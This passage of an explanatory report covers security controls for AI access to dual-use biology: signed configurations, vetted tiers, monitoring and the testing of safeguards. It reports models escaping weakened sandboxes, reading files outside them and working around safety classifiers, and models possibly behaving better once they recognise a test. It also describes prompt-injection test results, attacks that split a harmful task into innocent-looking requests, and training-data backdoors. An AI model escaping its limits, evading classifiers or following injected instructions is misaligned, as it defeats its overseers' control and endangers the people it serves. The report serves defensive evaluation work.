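|---|---|
| An employee proposes 0.95 through the normal process | The second approver, if the test results show what the change lets through |
| An intruder edits the settings file | The fingerprint check at loading |
| An intruder edits the file and its fingerprint in the manifest | The signature check, because the intruder can't sign the new manifest |
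| An intruder restores an old manifest that allowed 0.95 | The minimum version number |
| An intruder copies a test manifest onto a public server | The check on intended use |
| An intruder removes the checks from the loading software | Attestation, because the software's fingerprint has changed |
| An intruder changes the number in a running server's memory | None of these steps |

In the last case, the session records would also be misleading, because they would show the fingerprint of the approved manifest, whose threshold is 0.50, while the server was using 0.95. An investigator who trusted the records would rule out the real cause.

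### A bad change with two good signatures

Signing shows that the right people approved a configuration, but those people can be wrong. Both approvers might accept 0.95 because the edit arrived among forty others, or because the test requests didn't include any virology. The manifest would then apply the mistake to every server.

Anthropic's own settings caused a similar, long-lasting failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how a flag meant for internal use switched off the blocking of dangerous biology requests on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, used those platforms. The failure required no tampering, and checking the servers against a manifest that listed the flag would have found no mismatch during those eleven months.

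The same flag switched off the record of suspicious requests, so Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 go back through the raw conversations and read everything the contractors had written. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the 62 that weren't, plus a sample of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still said the discovery made it more likely that it has similar problems it doesn't know about, and it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

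A routine test could have found this much sooner. If a program had sent a few known dangerous requests through the contractor platforms each day, the first unblocked answer would have exposed the problem. Such a test has to use the same route as real users. The contractors' traffic never reached the classifiers, and a test on the public service could have missed this.

### A model poisoned before signing

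A fingerprint check can't detect a backdoor that an attacker planted through the training data, because the finished weights already contain it when the provider calculates their fingerprint. Later checks only confirm that the servers are running exactly those weights. *Caleta* says that its own check similarly doesn't show that the manifest is truthful or that the model is safe to open.

Signing the training data helps with part of this. The OpenSSF format can cover datasets, so a provider could sign each dataset on approval and allow training only on signed data. Forethought describes an insider who secretly adds untracked data to a training run, and this rule would prevent that if the training system enforced it. It wouldn't prevent training on a poisoned document that was already in the dataset when someone approved it. Nobody can read all the text that goes into a large model, so providers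 also have to test the finished model for hidden behaviour, but a well-made backdoor may not respond to any input the testers try.

### A fault after loading

A check at loading can't detect later changes, even those made a few seconds afterwards. Kliukovkin notes that in his design, another program sharing the server's storage could alter the files after the check but before the model reads them. He reduces this risk by giving the model's program read-only access, but he has to trust the other programs. If only the main program crashes and restarts, it also rereads the stored files without a new check.

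Imamura describes how a protected server can keep measuring files as it opens them and record the results in a log that programs on the server can add to but not rewrite. This would reveal an altered file, but not a flipped bit in weights already in memory.

To detect changes made after the model starts, the server has to check the weights again while it runs. *AttestLLM* (2025) does this for models on personal devices. At regular intervals, it picks a few of the model's layers at random, copies them into protected hardware and looks for a hidden watermark. The watermark is meant to identify the model's owner, so a very small change to the weights might leave it intact. A provider that holds the original weights could instead compare their fingerprint with that of the running copy, which would detect a single changed bit.

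Checking only a few layers at a time saves work but takes longer to find a fault. If a model has 80 layers and the server checks four at random every minute, it has a 5% chance each minute of checking a given damaged layer, and about a 95% chance of finding the damage within an hour. An hour is much shorter than eleven months, but an agent can answer many requests in that time. The classifier's threshold is a single number, so the server can compare it with the manifest before every request.

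## What is checked after an approved user has been let in?

A classifier running with the settings its provider approved can still make mistakes, such as holding up the postdoc's vaccine work or passing a request it should have stopped. Providers therefore vary classifier settings by access tier and use later checks to look for what the classifiers miss.

### What the public version of Fable blocks

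Anthropic classes biology requests as clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely benign but close to the line, or clearly benign. Fable 5's classifier is meant to flag everything harmful or dual-use, plus some of the borderline requests as a safety margin. When the model launched in June 2026, this margin covered almost all of biology, so even a student's homework question could go to the weaker model. Anthropic preferred this to delaying the launch for the weeks or months that a more precise classifier would have taken. Its tests had suggested that the model could give a malicious user abilities they could not find anywhere else.

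The August revision narrowed the margin, cutting biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing. For this revision, Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on changes to the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate restricted from permitted content, and then developed new training examples based on them.

That figure is of little use for judging the effect on professional research, because when Anthropic repeated it in September, the company described it as a fall in flags on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Someone who wants help understanding a blood test is now much more likely to get Fable's answer. The example laboratory gains almost nothing, because requests about life sciences research and development still go to an Opus model.

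Anthropic did not publish a rate of missed harmful requests alongside the 85%. It wrote only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. This omission is important because a provider can reduce false alarms just by making a classifier flag less of everything. Anthropic says the new version better distinguishes benign requests from dual-use ones, which is plausible after retraining. But without the miss rate, nobody outside the company can check how much of the 85% came from that improvement and how much from a looser threshold.

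Fallback protects against misuse only if the second model is clearly worse at the task. On a test of designing protein binders from scratch, Anthropic reports 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users could get, scored 79.1%. These scores don't show that fallback provides dangerous help, because customers use Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on and most binder design is ordinary medical research. But they suggest that a provider should remeasure the gap on each task whenever it updates either model.

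### Why vetted tiers rely more on later review

A classifier that checks requests as they arrive can stop a dangerous answer before anyone reads it, but it must return a result almost at once, usually based on one request or conversation. Someone who reviews the records the next day is too late to stop the answer but can read everything the account has asked, compare it with the approved project and telephone the laboratory.

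Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so they show how a provider can vary its checks by tier. The table shows how three requests would likely be handled.

| Request | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5 since August 2026 | Mythos for verified life scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a blood-test result | Often the weaker model | Fable answers in most cases | Mythos answers |
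| Design a more stable viral surface protein | The weaker model | The weaker model | Mythos probably answers |
| Help to make a weapon | The weaker model, which should refuse | The weaker model, which should refuse | The remaining safeguards should block it |

The vetted tier exists for cases like the one in the middle row. If the classifier blocked viral protein design in that tier too, the postdoc would have gone through vetting for nothing. So the provider lets her request through and depends more on noticing later if her work changes direction. It is better able to notice this because it knows her name, employer and stated project.

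How much a delay in review matters depends on the request. Someone with a harmful protein design must still order DNA and wait several days for delivery, so a review within a day could come in time. Advice that solves someone's last practical problem does its damage as soon as they read it, so even a permissive tier needs to block some requests immediately, but only those that no approved project would justify.

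### Ten malicious requests in a million

Later review takes people's time, and most of that time goes on false alarms. Imagine that a service receives a million requests, of which ten are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

malicious requests caught = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

About one alarm in 1,050 is real. At five minutes each, the alarms would take one reviewer 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks, and she would find a real case about once every two weeks. After a few hundred false alarms in a row, she may well stop reading carefully.

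Catching more of the malicious requests would barely change this. A classifier that caught all ten would add half a request to the total, while one that wrongly flagged 0.5% of requests instead of 1% would avoid 5,000 reviews.

With fallback, the system sends every flagged request to a weaker model, so nobody has to read the 10,000 false alarms, but those requests get somewhat worse answers. This is acceptable for most members of the public, but not for a virologist who gets worse answers every day.

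Vetting changes the calculation by separating these two groups. In the table, vetted scientists send 50,000 of the million requests, including one of the ten malicious requests. People without approval send the other nine.

| Group | Requests | Malicious | False alarms | Malicious requests caught | False alarms per request caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 9.5 | 1,050 |
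| Unvetted users | 950,000 | 9 | 9,500 | 8.55 | 1,110 |
| Vetted scientists, 1% wrongly flagged | 50,000 | 1 | 500 | 0.95 | 530 |
| Vetted scientists, 10% wrongly flagged | 50,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.95 | 5,260 |

The provider can now let automatic fallback handle alarms from unvetted users and have people review only those from vetted scientists. Reviewing five hundred alarms would take about 42 hours, roughly a week's work for one person. Reviewers should also work faster, because an alarm about a viral surface protein is less suspicious when the account belongs to a group with an approved project on that protein.

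The false-positive rate for virologists is probably higher than 1%, because their legitimate work closely resembles what the classifier is meant to flag. If it wrongly flagged 10% of their requests, reviewers would spend ten weeks reading to find one real case. A provider therefore needs a separate classifier, or at least separate thresholds, for its vetted tier.

Successful vetting also makes each alarm less likely to be real. If the provider had turned away the one dishonest researcher as well, all 500 alarms would be false, but the reviewers could not know this. They have to keep reading carefully even after months of finding nothing.

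### Requests that look harmless one at a time

The arithmetic is based on each request being either malicious or innocent, but someone can split a harmful job into individually innocent requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) mentions a cyberattack on about 50 organisations in which one AI agent gave parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Checking a single request would have revealed only a fragment of the attack.

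The same thing can happen in biology without any change in the wording of individual requests. The postdoc might ask how a viral protein folds, which parts of it antibodies recognise and how to produce it in cells. All three questions are routine in vaccine research. A reviewer would worry only if the questions together began to suggest a purpose other than making a vaccine, and would need to see the earlier questions as well as the latest one to notice this.

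Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, describe open-source software that tries to do this for one field, the editing of human genomes. It sits between an agent that plans an edit and the tool that orders the DNA. The agent submits its plan as a form with fixed fields, and the software ignores any explanation that comes with it. It then checks:

- what the edit would insert
- where in the genome it would go
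- what kind of change it would make
- whether children could inherit it
- how large it is

The software allows the plan, flags it for review or refuses it. An allowed plan gets a signed "passport", and in the team's setup the ordering tool won't run without one. Verified users can go ahead with a flagged plan during the review, but unverified users have to wait. Users can't go ahead with a refused plan, whatever their tier. A provider of hosted agents could sensibly copy this arrangement, since it lets vetted users work faster without exempting them from the strictest rules.

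A session monitor checks the log of earlier plans. It adds up the sizes of separate edits and looks for DNA fragments that would join into something longer. The team tested it with 120 attacks, and it caught them all. Half of the attacks split one very large change to the genome into deletions of fewer than 50,000 DNA letters each, and the other half split an inserted sequence into fragments.

This result is limited evidence of the monitor's effectiveness, because the team built both sets of attacks to exercise the two methods that the monitor uses. The team describes the experiment as a check that those methods work, "not a measure of robustness", and does not estimate how the monitor would perform against someone who divided the job in another way. The researchers call the monitor necessary but not sufficient.

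False alarms were rare in the same experiment. The main run had none, though with some other random starting values the monitor wrongly flagged one harmless case in 60. If the 50,000 requests from vetted scientists came from 500 projects, reviewers would have about eight wrongly flagged projects to read at that rate. That is a manageable number, although each project would take much longer to read than a single request because it would contain 100 requests on average.

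BioFirewall also refused none of 288 legitimate plans, but 280 of these differed only in the gene name. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues calculate that the true refusal rate could be as high as 1% if all 288 plans count as independent tests, and as high as 63% if only the three underlying templates do. The 63% figure seems closer to what the test can support.

The team separately tested whether software can recognise a toxin from its protein sequence, using 844 sequences with safer stand-ins for the proteins of real concern. A specialised classifier caught 72% of the toxin stand-ins, with a wide uncertainty range of 43% to 89%, and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the harmless sequences. The released software uses a simpler method, so the 72% figure doesn't apply to it.

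General language models did worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 let all 482 toxin stand-ins through. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to judge 368 of them, along with 24 of the 362 harmless sequences. Even if each refusal counts as an alarm, Opus caught 83% of the stand-ins and wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless sequences. At the same false-alarm rate, the specialised classifier caught almost 99%. A provider that uses a language model to review conversations should therefore have other software examine any sequences in them.

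BioFirewall deals with human genomes and leaves pathogen sequences to the companies that make DNA, so it would not cover the example laboratory's main project. It also relies on the form being accurate. If a hijacked agent described its plan wrongly, the software would check the wrong plan. The team did not test the step in which the agent describes its plan.

### Anthropic's September findings

Companies can also search for patterns across all their accounts, as Anthropic did for its September 2026 report on about 35 research efforts that might be related to weapons. Reuters wrote that the findings "met some skepticism", but did not name any critics or give their reasons.

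Anthropic was not certain that anyone meant harm. The chikungunya grant request, for example, could have come from someone who wanted to know which mutations to watch for. Press coverage of the account did not give the number of biology conversations searched or the number of alarms staff dismissed, so readers can't tell whether the 35 were the clearest cases among thousands or nearly everything that looked odd.

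The hidden locations and replacement accounts in some cases are more suspicious than the research topics alone, but they could also be innocent if the users only wanted a tool that isn't sold in their country.

It is hard to say how Anthropic's own interests would have influenced its account. Reuters notes that within the same two weeks, its chief executive called for slower AI development while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alarming findings would support the call for a slowdown but might complicate the share sale. The account is decent evidence that Anthropic's monitoring finds research worth asking about, but much weaker evidence that anyone was building a weapon. Independent biosecurity specialists could reduce the uncertainty by reading the conversations, as METR's investigators examined records at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

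### Who should hold the records?

This kind of review is impossible if the provider deletes each conversation as soon as it has answered. Many business customers had agreements for such deletion, known as zero data retention. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring those customers to accept 30 days' storage of their conversations when they used its Mythos-class models, which include Fable. Individual subscribers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

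Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that security requires the provider to keep data long enough to compare sessions and accounts, because the most sophisticated misuse can stretch over many of them. Stored records also help to catch stolen credentials. A thief who uses the postdoc's token may send requests that look normal by themselves and stand out only when compared with her usual work.

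Customers with secret research have a serious objection to having their prompts stored, though. A drug company's prompts can reveal which disease it is working on, which molecules have failed and what it plans to patent. Each stored copy adds to the risk of theft, and the company may also distrust whoever holds it. People familiar with Anthropic's efforts told Reuters that customers may worry about Anthropic learning from their drug programmes, which could compete with its own, even though it walls off their data. Anthropic has its own biology laboratory and has said it will do early drug research. It says that it is working on needs the industry would not address, and that it isn't running clinical trials for now.

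Anthropic warned that the rule posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one (quoted by Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). OpenAI offers zero data retention to eligible customers who use its most advanced models.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is Anthropic's compromise, which it says it developed with more than 100 customers. The company announced the system on 1 September 2026 and opened it to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. It works roughly like this:

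1. Prompts and answers go into the customer's own cloud storage, where they stay for 30 days. The customer holds the encryption keys and decides who may read them. Anthropic's system promptly deletes its temporary copies.
2. Monitoring software scans the stored conversations from time to time for patterns across requests, including attempts to develop biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs this software.
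3. If the software finds something, it creates a Safety Case. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, lists the contents as the category of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the flagged conversations. The case contains none of the text.
4. The customer's security team reads the conversations, decides what to do and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic receives an alert too, but its staff can't open the conversations.

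The records still exist for a month, so "zero data retention" describes only Anthropic's servers. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company for the storage. Help Net Security reports that nobody may use the stored data to train models or classifiers, and that support for Microsoft's service is still to come.

EFS would help the example laboratory most if someone stole the postdoc's token. The alert would reach people who could ask her in person whether the requests were hers, while an Anthropic employee reading the same conversations would have to guess. The monitoring can also detect an agent that breaks into a database its user never asked it to open.

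It would work less well against the postdoc herself. A university's security team can recognize the signs of a stolen password but may not know whether a question about a viral protein is alarming. The university would need to send biology cases to its biosafety officer, who would have to read them in time to act. The 30-day limit is also short for vaccine research, where a project can last for years. A slow change of direction might be obvious over six months but not within any single month.

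The arrangement is weakest when the institution supports the dangerous work. The Safety Case then goes to the people responsible for the misuse, or to their colleagues, and Anthropic has only the alert and whatever they choose to report. Anthropic could presumably still close the account, but it would have to decide without reading any conversations. If the September investigation depended on staff reading what users had written, Anthropic could not conduct a similar one for these customers.

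It is also unclear how many scientists can use EFS. Anthropic says EFS makes its Mythos models compatible with zero data retention, but didn't say in its September announcement whether members of the Life Sciences Verification Program are eligible. A small academic group may not have its own cloud account or a security team to receive the alerts.

Metz describes an early OpenAI trial of "private inference", which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its computers process them. Any monitoring would then have to run inside the protected system, and OpenAI's staff could not read a conversation to check whether an alarm was false.

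For dual-use biology, a provider could grant access only to laboratories that agree to let an outside biosafety specialist, bound to secrecy, read the conversations that the software flags. The laboratory would keep its records and its keys. The specialist would see some unpublished work, so a drug company might still refuse. But the provider would no longer have to rely on an institution's assurances about its own staff, and the laboratory's other conversations would stay private.

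## How are these controls tested, and what have the tests found?

An outside specialist who reads flagged conversations can help only if the software flags the right ones, so the provider has to test the software with conversations it should flag. The other controls need the same kind of test. For example, sending a dangerous request every day would have exposed the fault on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

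The table pairs each control with a test that could show it failing.

| Control | Test | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Mock applications, some false and some genuine | Share of impostors wrongly admitted, share of real researchers wrongly refused |
| Sign-in | Simulated theft of a token or API key | Time to detection, time to revocation |
| Limits on the agent | Papers and tool results with hidden instructions | Attack success, per attempt and per scenario |
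| Weight storage | Penetration test, in which hired specialists try to remove a dummy file | Amount taken before the alarm, time to detection |
| Configuration | A deliberate change in a test copy of the service | Whether the server refuses to start, time to detection |
| Safety classifiers | Red-teaming, in which experts try to get past the safeguards, plus ordinary requests from approved scientists | Harmful requests missed, harmless requests flagged |
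| Later review | A planted series of conversations that drifts away from the approved project | Time until a reviewer contacts the laboratory |

A provider has to measure both how often its vetting admits impostors and how often it refuses legitimate applicants, because it could admit no impostors by refusing everyone. It also has to measure detection and revocation times separately. Time to detection runs from the start of an attack to the first alarm, and time to revocation runs from the alarm until the stolen credential stops working. Anthropic took about two weeks to detect the contractors' stolen API key, but then no more than 90 minutes to contain the problem.

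### Fake applicants, stolen tokens and dummy files

To test vetting, someone working with the provider's permission submits applications that she already knows to be genuine or fake. Some are from invented researchers, and others are from real researchers at small or unfamiliar institutions, whom reviewers are most likely to reject by mistake. Changing one item at a time shows which evidence the reviewers check. Anthropic asks applicants to its cybersecurity programme for sources it can check independently, such as public registries, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A test application to that programme that offers only a profile page should fail.

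In the cybersecurity programme, refused applicants can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic aims to decide on the lowest tier within two days, so a persistent impostor could apply about 40 times a year. If each application had an independent 2% chance of success, the impostor would have a 55% chance of getting in within the year. Reviewers would probably notice 40 applications under one name, so the mock applications should include repeat attempts under different names.

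Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published error rates for its life-science vetting. The main reason to use mock applications is that error rates are hard to calculate from real ones. A provider rarely learns that it refused an honest applicant, and it may never learn that it admitted a dishonest one.

The example laboratory can run its own small version of the sign-in test. With permission from the university and the provider, a colleague uses a copy of the postdoc's session token on another computer, and the group records how long it takes anyone to object. If nobody has objected by evening, the postdoc reports the token stolen and times how long it keeps working. An even easier test is to try a departed student's API keys the day after she leaves.

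Testers of weight storage can use a dummy file with the same size and protection as the real weights. They shouldn't move the real weights, because the test could lead to their theft. Companies have good reason to keep the details of these tests secret, but they could publish how many they ran and how long detection took without helping an attacker much.

A tester might raise the classifier's threshold from 0.50 to 0.95 in a test copy of the configuration and check that the server refuses to start. She should then make the same change in a running server's memory and see whether any later check detects it.

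### Anthropic's test of its cyber tiers

Access tiers are one of the few controls with detailed public results. In October 2026, Anthropic reported running Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out cyber operations with several stages. The model made five attempts at each of ten challenges under each level of access. Help Net Security gives the results:

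| Access | Runs that met a block | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No special access | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50, at some point | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The model's success rate under Red Team Access was 68%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports 67.6% with no safeguards at all, so the safeguards in that tier cost an approved tester nothing measurable on these challenges. (No whole number of successes in 50 runs gives 67.6%, so that comparison presumably used a different number of runs.)

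The Defense Access result is harder to interpret. That tier covers defensive work such as analysing malware, while simulated attacks belong to the tier above, so the 46 blocks look correct and the four successes look like runs that should have been blocked. A run blocked partway through may also have already produced something useful, which a count of blocked runs doesn't measure.

The test shows that the tiers differ in what they let the model do, but not that they keep impostors out, because the testers set the level of access themselves without going through vetting. The test also concerned cybersecurity, so its results may not apply to the biology classifier, which uses different rules. A comparable test for the example laboratory would run the same protein-design tasks on both Fable and Mythos, including tasks that no approved project would justify.

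### How much do 50 blocked runs prove?

A safeguard that blocks 50 runs out of 50 could still fail now and then. If it fails with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 3%, 50 runs would produce no failures about 22% of the time, compared with about 4.5% of the time at a failure rate of 6%. Statisticians often treat 5% as the point at which a result becomes hard to attribute to luck. By that standard, after *n* independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 6% for 50 trials.

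Anthropic's 50 runs were five attempts at each of ten challenges, so they were not independent. If the classifier reacts to the subject of a challenge, it will probably treat all five attempts alike. If it always does, the test has only ten independent trials, and the formula gives an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate. The right limit is between 6% and 26%, depending on how much the five attempts had in common.

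To support a claim that the safeguard fails less than 1% of the time, the provider would need about 300 independent trials without a failure. Running the same ten challenges 30 times each would not be enough, because repeated runs of the same challenge are not independent. The provider would need many more challenges.

The success rate under Defense Access is also uncertain. The four successes amount to a rate of 8%, but even if the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

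This arithmetic applies only to requests like the ones in the test, so it doesn't show how the classifier would handle a kind of request that nobody thought to include.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Tests for prompt injection have become harder as attackers' methods have improved. AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich introduced in 2024, gives an agent everyday jobs such as handling email or bank payments and hides instructions in the data it reads. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) used AgentDojo to test an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. New attacks that the institute and its British counterpart developed for this model raised the success rate to 81%. The agent had not become weaker, so the first test had understated its vulnerability by using weaker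 attacks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which reports the company's tests of the model, contains both kinds of measurement. One benchmark, from the security company Gray Swan, uses a fixed set of 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. Other tests used Shade, an automated attacker trained on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models. The browser test used attacks that people first developed against the older Opus 4.7.

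Anthropic ran most of these tests with and without "probes", software that inspects each tool result for injected instructions before the model acts on it. The browser test added a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts without probes | Scenarios with at least one success | Successful attempts with added protection | Scenarios with at least one success |
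|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first Shade attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's graphical interface | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

On Gray Swan's fixed attacks, the success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for 15. The stronger Shade attacker succeeded in more than half of its attempts on coding tasks, so the Gray Swan benchmark alone overstates how well the model resists attacks.

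Anthropic says the Shade tests use a deliberately permissive threat model. Shade is given the scenarios in advance and gets 200 attempts at each, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with each attempt. This is a fair reason not to read 57% as the risk to an ordinary customer. But someone who wants to hijack a widely used scientific agent can buy a subscription and practise on it, so the only unknowns are the laboratory's own files and tools. An attacker also needs only one success, and although the probes cut successful attempts by more than three quarters, Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

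Repeated attacks on an AI agent are not independent trials. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, the Opus 4.6 system card of February 2026 reports that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model worked through a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 86% after ten. Some scenarios must therefore have been easy to attack while others resisted every attempt, so the average success rate is a poor estimate of the rate in any one scenario.

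The most useful result for providers of scientific agents is that attacks in the stronger Shade test succeeded only against the fallback model. When Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier flags a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it. Coding scenarios with hidden attacks often look like cybersecurity, so Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests in this test. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

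So a safeguard against misuse sent the work to a model that was easier to hijack. The measured difference between the models may overstate the real one, because the classifier decided which requests Fable answered and may have withheld those with the most dangerous attacks. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers affect one another. The fixed benchmark would not have revealed the problem, because attacks there succeeded at nearly the same rate in runs that fell back (one of 1,653) and runs that didn't (four of 5,471).

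The example laboratory's requests would mostly fall back to Opus 5 instead. The browser test gives a rough idea of the effect. Sessions fell back to Opus 4.8 in 11% of the 1,100 attempts and to Opus 5 in 5%. These percentages and the number of successful attacks on each model imply that about 17% of the attacks that reached Opus 4.8 worked, compared with about 2% for Opus 5 and 1% for Fable 5.1. The Opus 5 figure is based on a single success, so it could easily be several times higher or lower. If fallback makes injection easier, approved researchers may be somewhat better protected, because fewer of their requests fall back from Mythos to another model, but Anthropic ran these injection tests on the public version.

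Results from different reports may not be directly comparable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on zero successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, which is still consistent with a failure rate of about 2%. It also gives a 2.0% attack success rate for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, but Anthropic's September figure for the same model is 4.8%. By then the test had nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, and it included answers from fallback models, so the higher figure doesn't mean that Opus 5 got worse. Gray Swan also found that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason first, and it corrected them for the September report.

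None of these tests put the agent in a laboratory. SciSafetyBench, from 2025, comes closer to scientific work, with 240 high-risk research tasks in six fields and 120 tasks about the risks of using scientific tools. It helps show whether an agent recognises dangerous work, but not whether a particular laboratory's network limits and approval steps hold. Li and colleagues' test of AEGIS examined limits of that kind, but used only four attacks.

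The example laboratory could test its agent with 20 old papers, each containing a harmless hidden instruction, such as adding a particular word to the summary. If the agent follows none of them, the true rate at which it follows such instructions could still be as high as about 14%, assuming the 20 instructions differ enough to count as independent. If it follows one, the laboratory has learned something it could not have learned from a general benchmark, and can check whether the agent could have sent a file out.

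### Agents that leave their sandbox

Providers also need to know whether an agent will exceed its task without being attacked. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios. The models could solve most of these only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

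That is a large improvement, but 3.1% is still more than 50 scenarios. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were also more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that they were being tested. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the models recognising the test, in which case they might behave less well in real work. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour harder to predict. A network filter avoids this problem because it blocks the same connections whether or not the model recognises a test.

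Outside testers can find problems that a company's own tests miss. A partner of Anthropic noticed Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox through a software flaw, then investigated and found that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same flaw. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic also found Fable 5.1 working around safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01% of the responses checked. Testing alone would require about 30,000 independent trials without a failure to rule out behaviour that rare, so providers also need to monitor live use.

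### Expert attacks on classifiers

A classifier's error rates depend on who is trying to get past it. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the maximum score on a fixed set of harmful cybersecurity requests. This suggests that they handle obvious requests well, but the test can no longer show whether the next version is better. Anthropic therefore also uses an automated attacker that can send the model up to 400 messages, see which ones the classifier blocks, and return to an earlier point to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted this attacker about as well as Fable 5 did.

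Trajectory Labs, an outside company, spent about 74 hours attacking the same safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests. Its testers did not produce a complete working attack with Fable 5.1 alone, and they found no universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on every task. They reported 11 possible failures, but Anthropic concluded that all 11 were work its policy permits. In ten of them, the testers had split the task into requests that were each defensive or educational on their own.

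Whether those ten count as failures depends on what the classifier is supposed to do. It correctly applied its rules to each request, but the testers still got help with parts of a task it would have blocked as a whole. The postdoc's three routine questions about a viral protein raise the same difficulty. Anthropic judged the results of this test of its own product, so a second reviewer would have been useful.

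Anthropic rates the severity of a jailbreak by how much it adds to what the attacker could already do, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. A method that worked once after 70 hours of expert effort would rank well below one that anybody could copy from a forum.

Biology red-teaming is harder to score than cybersecurity red-teaming. In a cybersecurity test, software can check whether an attack worked on an isolated machine. It would be unsafe to follow a set of instructions to see whether they produce a dangerous virus, so specialists have to judge the text, and they may disagree. They also need to know which parts a trained person could already find in textbooks.

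The November release of Fable 5.2 shows why both error rates matter. In early use, Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1, and 55% fewer blocks overall. Help Net Security also reports Anthropic's claim that its safeguards are as robust as before. As with the 85% cut in August, outsiders would need the miss rates to check this. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and the company Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release. Their tests are useful evidence about the model's abilities but don't measure the public classifier's error rate.

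### Agreeing on a pass mark first

Results are more convincing when the provider has said beforehand what would count as failing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. Describe the full set of safeguards.
3. Collect and document evidence that they are sufficient.
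4. Plan how to keep assessing them after release.
5. Justify whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's latest system card, examines an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on demanding scientific problems, including one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 has not reached its higher threshold for biological risk, but complains that the company hasn't made clear what result would have crossed it.

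Applying the same discipline to vetting tests would make claims based on them more accurate, but the tests would take more work. To show that fewer than one impostor in 100 gets in, a provider would need to test about 300 varied mock applications and admit none. At two hours each, reviewing them would take one person 15 working weeks. Thirty is more realistic, but even if reviewers catch them all, the provider can claim only that fewer than about one impostor in ten gets in. It should publish that figure, and it can add new mock applications every month until it has enough for a stronger claim.

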